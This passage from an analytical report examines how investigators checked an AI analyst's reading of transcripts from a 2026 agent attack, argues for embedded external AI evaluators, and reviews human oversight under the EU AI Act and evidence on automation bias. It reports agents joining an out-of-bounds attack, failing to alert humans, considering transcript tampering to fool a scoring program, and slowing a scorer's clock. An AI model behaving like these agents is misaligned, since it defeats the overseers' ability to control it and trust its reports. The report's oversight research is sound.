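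The list of messages existed independently of the transcripts, so this check could reveal a missing transcript by turning up a message without an author. Who posted a message is also a factual question, and a person can confirm the answer by looking at one place in a transcript.

The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the AI estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and comparing them with the AI's estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The method was less reliable where known times were scarce, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

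### Where spot checks failed

Conclusions about the agents' motives and honesty were much harder to check. The arithmetic of a spot check works only if the checker chooses findings at random, each check is a separate piece of evidence, and she can recognise an error. None of these conditions held for most of the findings.

People mostly read passages that the analysis agents had flagged. They could therefore check whether the AI's best examples were sound, but this gave them little evidence about the average finding.

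The findings were also not independent, since one cause could make many of them wrong. Suppose an investigator checks 60 anecdotes, ten from each of six randomly chosen analysis agents, and finds no errors. If an agent that goes wrong tends to do so in all of its anecdotes, perhaps because it misunderstood the attack, then she has in effect made only six checks. She can be 95% confident only that fewer than 39% of the agents went wrong, whereas 60 independent checks would have brought the limit below 5%. Choosing single anecdotes at random from all the agents would avoid this but take much longer, because she would have to learn the background to each one from scratch.

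The draft figure with missing data shows another form of the problem. Every point on it could have been correct, so checking individual points would not have revealed the mistake. The investigators had to notice that the whole figure looked wrong, or compare it with another source.

It was also hard to recognise an error. If a checker spots a share *s* of the errors she looks at, the formula becomes

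*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

A checker who recognises half of the errors needs 119 clean findings instead of 59 to rule out an error rate of 5%, and one who recognises a fifth needs 299. Nobody knows what *s* was in this investigation. It was probably lowest for charitable readings, because a person who asks an analysis agent to explain a confusing passage may get the same reading again.

Omissions are the most serious difficulty, because checking a sample of Sol's findings can't reveal passages that Sol overlooked. The investigators could have sampled the original transcripts instead, but these were far too long. If Sol had missed important behaviour in 20 of the 1,300 transcripts, reading 59 chosen at random would give about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the 20. At 100 hours per transcript, reading them would take about three working years.

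It would take less work to read a few transcripts closely by hand, list everything of interest in them, and then check how much of it Sol had found. Researchers have measured detection rates for AI auditors on labelled logs and for auditing agents on planted faults, and this would measure Sol's on real cases from the incident. Reading even one transcript this way would probably have taken much of the six days, though, so it would need to happen outside an emergency.

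### Was the AI worth using?

Wijk and colleagues argue that without AI, a similar investigation of this much data would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They are right. They could have demanded more time, and OpenAI did extend the original two days to six, but no realistic extension would have let three people read everything. Without AI, they would have had to study a few dozen messages and some fragments of transcripts, mostly ones that OpenAI had pointed out. They would have misinterpreted less, but they might never have discovered that their first set of transcripts was missing most of the attack.

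The audit's most reliable findings are claims that something happened. A few confirmed examples are enough to prove that agents joined the attack despite knowing it was out of bounds. The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it relies on Sol's classifications, but only a large error would change anyone's view of the incident.

Claims that something did *not* happen are weaker. The sweep for agents that tried to alert humans found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did it. This could be an undercount, but Sol's bias toward charitable readings makes that less likely, since it should have made Sol more likely to report an agent that considered doing the right thing.

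The same bias makes findings that flatter the agents less reliable. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents explained their interest in tampering with transcripts as a way to fool the automatic scoring program, never as a way to fool people. Because this reassuring result comes from a reader that tends to be too generous, it should be checked by hand more than the less flattering ones. The investigators also suspect that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

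### Making such assessments routine

The investigators had to learn how the data worked, negotiate for more of it and correct their methods during a crisis. METR thinks outsiders should assess companies regularly instead. It piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, which led to the *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that companies usually withhold. METR's *June 2026 progress report* concludes that, for misalignment risks, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than the current practice of assessing a single model when it is publicly released.

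The July attack supports this. The main model involved was for research and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a pre-release audit would not have examined it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of finished models could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

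METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much the terms of an assessment can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results. The first was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

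| Assessment | Evidence | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI; interviews with staff | Redact non-public information |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part, or veto publication |
| Automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose this, and whether its findings depended on it |

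Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in October. In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the evidence for that disagreement, so METR's right to say whether redactions mattered is important.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously instead of reviewing them occasionally, and that they publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would start with how a company monitors its own agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned.

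On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Even with better access, auditors would need to work out what to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra still thinks these roles are valuable for outsiders, but for now their work is closer to research than to financial auditing.

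Better access won't reduce the amount of reading either. An evaluator who can see all of a company's logs will depend on AI even more than the three investigators did with 1,300 transcripts. But if she is at the company all year, she can read some of the logs by hand, measure what each available model misses, and choose which model to use before the next incident.

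## Human oversight under the EU AI Act, and whether people can provide it

The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack decided for themselves how closely to check the AI that did their reading. The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. This standard is hard to meet because experiments have repeatedly found that people supervising automation miss its errors or overrule it when it is right.

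### The duties in Article 14

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, places the main burden on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. They must enable overseers to perform the first six duties in the table, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

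| Duty | What the overseer must be able to do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding limits | Know what the system can and cannot do | In or on the loop |
| Watching for anomalies | Monitor the system, and detect and address malfunctions | Mainly on the loop |
| Awareness of automation bias | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Mainly in the loop |
| Interpreting output | Read the output correctly, using the tools available | In or on the loop |
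| Overriding | Disregard or override an output, reverse it, or decide not to use the system | In the loop to disregard; on the loop to reverse |
| Stopping | Halt the system in a safe state | Mainly on the loop |
| Two-person rule | Confirm an identification, separately from a second person, before anyone acts on it | In the loop |

The two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. It is the only part of Article 14 that always requires a human in the loop, though EU or national law may waive it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

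The other duties concern what the overseer is able to do rather than her results. She must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs she may accept. It also doesn't cover the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but needs an experiment to find out whether the overseer would press it at the right moment.

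### What deployers must do, and when

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't mention the overseer's time, although a regulator might count it as part of "support".

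None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27 and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which are the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as machinery, the date is August 2, 2028. The delay covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of the companies that provide and use them, according to Steptoe, another law firm. HumanXAI (2026) says that systems already on the market by the deadline need not comply unless somebody substantially modifies them. A vendor therefore has a reason to release a hiring tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

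### Does an auditing tool count as high-risk?

AI systems used for auditing do not usually seem to count as high-risk under the Act. Annex III does not list auditing as a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make classification depend largely on a system's intended purpose. According to the guidelines, not all software is an AI system, and a lender's alarm that compares an approval rate with a fixed threshold probably isn't one. An auditing agent built on a language model is an AI system, but testing a shopping assistant or reading a coding agent's logs is not on the high-risk list.

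Whether an auditing system is high-risk may depend on whether the audit is part of a decision about a person. According to a Mondaq summary of the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. University admission is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. If a fairness monitor like Unica's influences which applicants the university rejects, the monitor and the scoring program might count as one high-risk system.

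The Act also contains an exemption that seems suited to auditing tools. Addleshaw Goddard describes it as covering tools that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that searches a bank's past loan decisions for unusual ones and reports them to a manager might qualify. Unica's monitor probably would not, because it checks a program's score before any person has finished assessing the applicant. These are inferences from draft guidelines, so a court or regulator could decide otherwise.

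### Applying the duties to an AI auditor

Even where Article 14 does not apply, it is a useful test of whether a person can supervise an automated audit. The AI auditor in the earlier example reads 100,000 logs, 1,000 of which contain a real fault. It correctly flags 980 of those and wrongly flags 4,950 harmless logs.

To understand the auditor's limits, its supervisor needs to know how often it detects each kind of fault, measured on logs like her company's. An average from a public benchmark could hide a serious weakness. To interpret its output, she needs to know that only 17% of its flags in this batch are right. Otherwise she may take a score of 10 out of 10 to mean a fault is almost certain.

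Anomalies are harder to detect, because an auditor that no longer detects a fault produces fewer flags, just as it would if there were fewer faults. To catch this, the company could add 50 logs with known faults to each batch. If the auditor normally flags 49 of them and one month flags only 40, something has gone wrong. To limit automation bias, the supervisor could judge some logs before seeing the auditor's verdict.

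The human overseer can only correct false alarms by overriding the system, unless she also has access to the unflagged logs, time to read a sample of them, and the power to reopen cases.

If a human overseer switches off an AI auditor, the agents it was watching carry on unchecked, so stopping it may not be safe. A factory robot, by contrast, usually becomes less dangerous when it halts. A proper stop procedure would have to pause the agents as well, or put people in the auditor's place.

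The two-person rule would not apply here, but the company could adopt it for verdicts that are hard to undo, such as clearing an agent to handle customers' money.

### Why watching automation is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such supervision tends to fail. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator.
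2. The company then asks the operator to check the machine and take over when it fails.
3. The operator's remaining work is whatever the designers could not automate, which often includes the hardest cases.
4. Operators who no longer do the ordinary work lose practice.
5. They therefore face the hardest cases with less skill than they had before.

Bainbridge also thought that no operator could check in real time whether a computer was following its rules correctly. The operator could only judge whether the results looked acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), quotes her at length and describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots failed to recognise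 a stall that they had too little training to handle by hand.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, which isn't true of every audit. For example, anyone who opened the code could have caught the agent that slowed the scoring program's clock. Judging why an agent did something is much closer to what she had in mind. Her fourth step is also a warning to audit firms, because a junior auditor who has only ever read AI summaries may not know what to look for in a raw log.

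### When people follow wrong advice

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The people without it did better on the monitoring task.

Participants with the automated aid missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The supervisor of an AI auditor can make both kinds of error, by overlooking a faulty log because the auditor did not flag it or by accepting a false alarm.

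Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, incorrect advice on choosing antidepressants lowered accuracy when it came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The clinicians may have stopped checking the advice because the explanation seemed plausible.

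People who oversee algorithms can trust them too much or overrule them too often. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives examples of both. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the real rate. Judges in the United States often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

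The EDPS says it is well documented that supervisors become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, although it gives no figures. This effect could easily cancel out the benefit of a better auditor. Suppose an AI auditor flags 98% of faults and a human reviewer recognises 90% of those flagged faults as real. Together they catch 88% of faults. If real faults become so rare that the reviewer starts dismissing 40% of the flagged ones as false alarms, they catch only 59%, even though the auditor still flags 98%.

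Airports deal with this by testing screeners during ordinary work. Software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times, then shows the screeners whether they caught them. A company could similarly hide known faults among the flags a log reviewer checks, but it would need a fair number to estimate her detection rate precisely. If she caught 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she caught 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

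### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an online experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. It had three stages:

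1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

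The AI graded each applicant and explained the grade. The researchers also warned the professionals who had the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

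The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed both only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

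But even though the professionals ignored much of the generic AI's advice, its bias still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. The warning did not prevent this, which casts doubt on how well the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will work. The warning may have helped a little, but there was no comparison group that used the generic AI without one.

The stakes were low, with average earnings of about €6 for the human resources staff and €4.40 for the bankers, and nobody's career depended on the choices. But in follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals described similar pressures in their real work. They said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

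The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends moving from individual overseers to a wider system that includes continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment supports this. A bias that changes a small share of choices can't be detected in any single pair of applicants, but it can be detected in the totals, which New York's bias audits use.

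### Green's case against oversight rules

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such rules can do harm:

1. Governments accept risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
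3. The condition therefore does not remove the risk.
4. It still reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected.
5. When something goes wrong, the overseer gets the blame, although agency leaders and vendors made the more important choices.
6. Oversight rules can therefore legitimise flawed systems and protect the people most responsible for them.

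His example of the fifth step is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers for misusing the system, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The second premise is well supported but has exceptions. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no one can check when they are made. An overseer has a better chance of catching errors when she can see the machine's evidence, as Samuel Bowman could when he picked out the saboteurs among five Claude models.

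The AI Act partly addresses the fourth premise. Oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and a company can't escape the others by appointing an overseer. Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. This closes a loophole that Green found in rules on "solely" automated decisions, where a token human might be enough to avoid the rules. But under the guidelines, human involvement can still support an argument that a system does only limited or preparatory work, so part of the loophole may return.

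The fifth premise is harder to answer. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing and supporting competent overseers, which should make it harder to blame everything on one employee, though a company could still try. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask after a failure why the system left so many alerts unmanaged, not just why the operator missed one.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it. They would test how well ordinary people do this in a laboratory, then test practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. He adds that even perfect oversight would not justify some systems, because an accurate surveillance tool can still violate rights.

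His argument is about governments, but a company could make the same mistake if it advertises that a person reviews every finding of its AI auditor but doesn't publish how many planted errors that person catches.

### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be wrong, with an example of each.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
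| Conditions will be as the designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand difficult cases to a person | A British health app's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's reoffending scores |
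| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes |
| Operators have workable ways to override | Some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
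| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or information to challenge IBM's cancer software |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a domestic violence risk tool |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show when it killed a pedestrian |
| Operators mean to protect people | Australian welfare staff under pressure for volume sent out debt notices without proper review |

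In most of these cases, oversight is already known to have failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Some are also ambiguous. For example, the Durham officers may have followed the scores because they agreed with them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether police catch the system's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and police overrule it 50 times. If they overrule exactly the wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If they choose at random, they correct two or three errors but reverse about 47 correct recommendations, which leaves around 95 errors instead of 50. The agreement rate is 95% in both scenarios, so an auditor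 of human oversight has to find out which decisions people overrule.

The paper recommends such audits, enough time for each review, training on real failures, and channels for complaints from the people affected. It also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or decide independently, with neither seeing the other's answer. Independent review costs more but keeps the first reviewer's mistake from influencing the second, and it fits Article 14's requirement for separate verification more naturally.

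For high-volume systems, the EDPS suggests reviewing samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It warns that sampling may reveal harm only after it has happened. It also draws on Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into institutions, for instance by rotating overseers so they do not grow too close to the company. Critics have the same worry about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

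### What helps people intervene

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to act, and suitable intentions. It adds expertise and time. Training and interface design have been shown to help with only some of these conditions.

Interface design has its best record in improving the information people get, though adding explanations has had mixed results. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and there is a reward for getting it right. Other experiments found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Green considers it more promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the machine's answer, which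 has improved results in experiments. When an AI auditor explains a flag, it should link to the exact command or message so that the reviewer can check the evidence instead of relying on a persuasive summary.

Training improves competence up to a point. The EDPS cites research on process control in which people who experienced the automation's failures during training showed less automation bias. Green, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that the bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the machine's output. A log reviewer should therefore practise on faults that her AI auditor has missed, but her employer should not assume that this has eliminated her automation bias.

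Training and design can't do much about a shortage of time. A good interface might save the reviewer a few minutes per log, but her employer can cancel the gain by giving her more logs. The EDPS points to aviation research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Extra time doesn't guarantee less bias, since the people who saw GPT-4's suggested labels for Covid vaccine discussions took longer but still tended to accept them.

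A designer can supply a stop button, but the employer has to give staff the authority to press it. The Polish advisers were formally allowed to overrule their software, but this helped little where their managers forbade it. A person supervising an AI auditor is in a similar position if every pause delays a product launch and she reports to whoever runs the launch.

The evidence is weakest for remedies aimed at overseers' motives. The EDPS recommends ethical training and a culture of accountability, but cites no experiment showing that these make overseers intervene more often when they should. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre knew about bias and still put their employer first. A company that wants its supervisor to find errors would do better to have her report to someone outside the product team, and to judge her by how many planted faults she catches instead of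 how many logs she clears.
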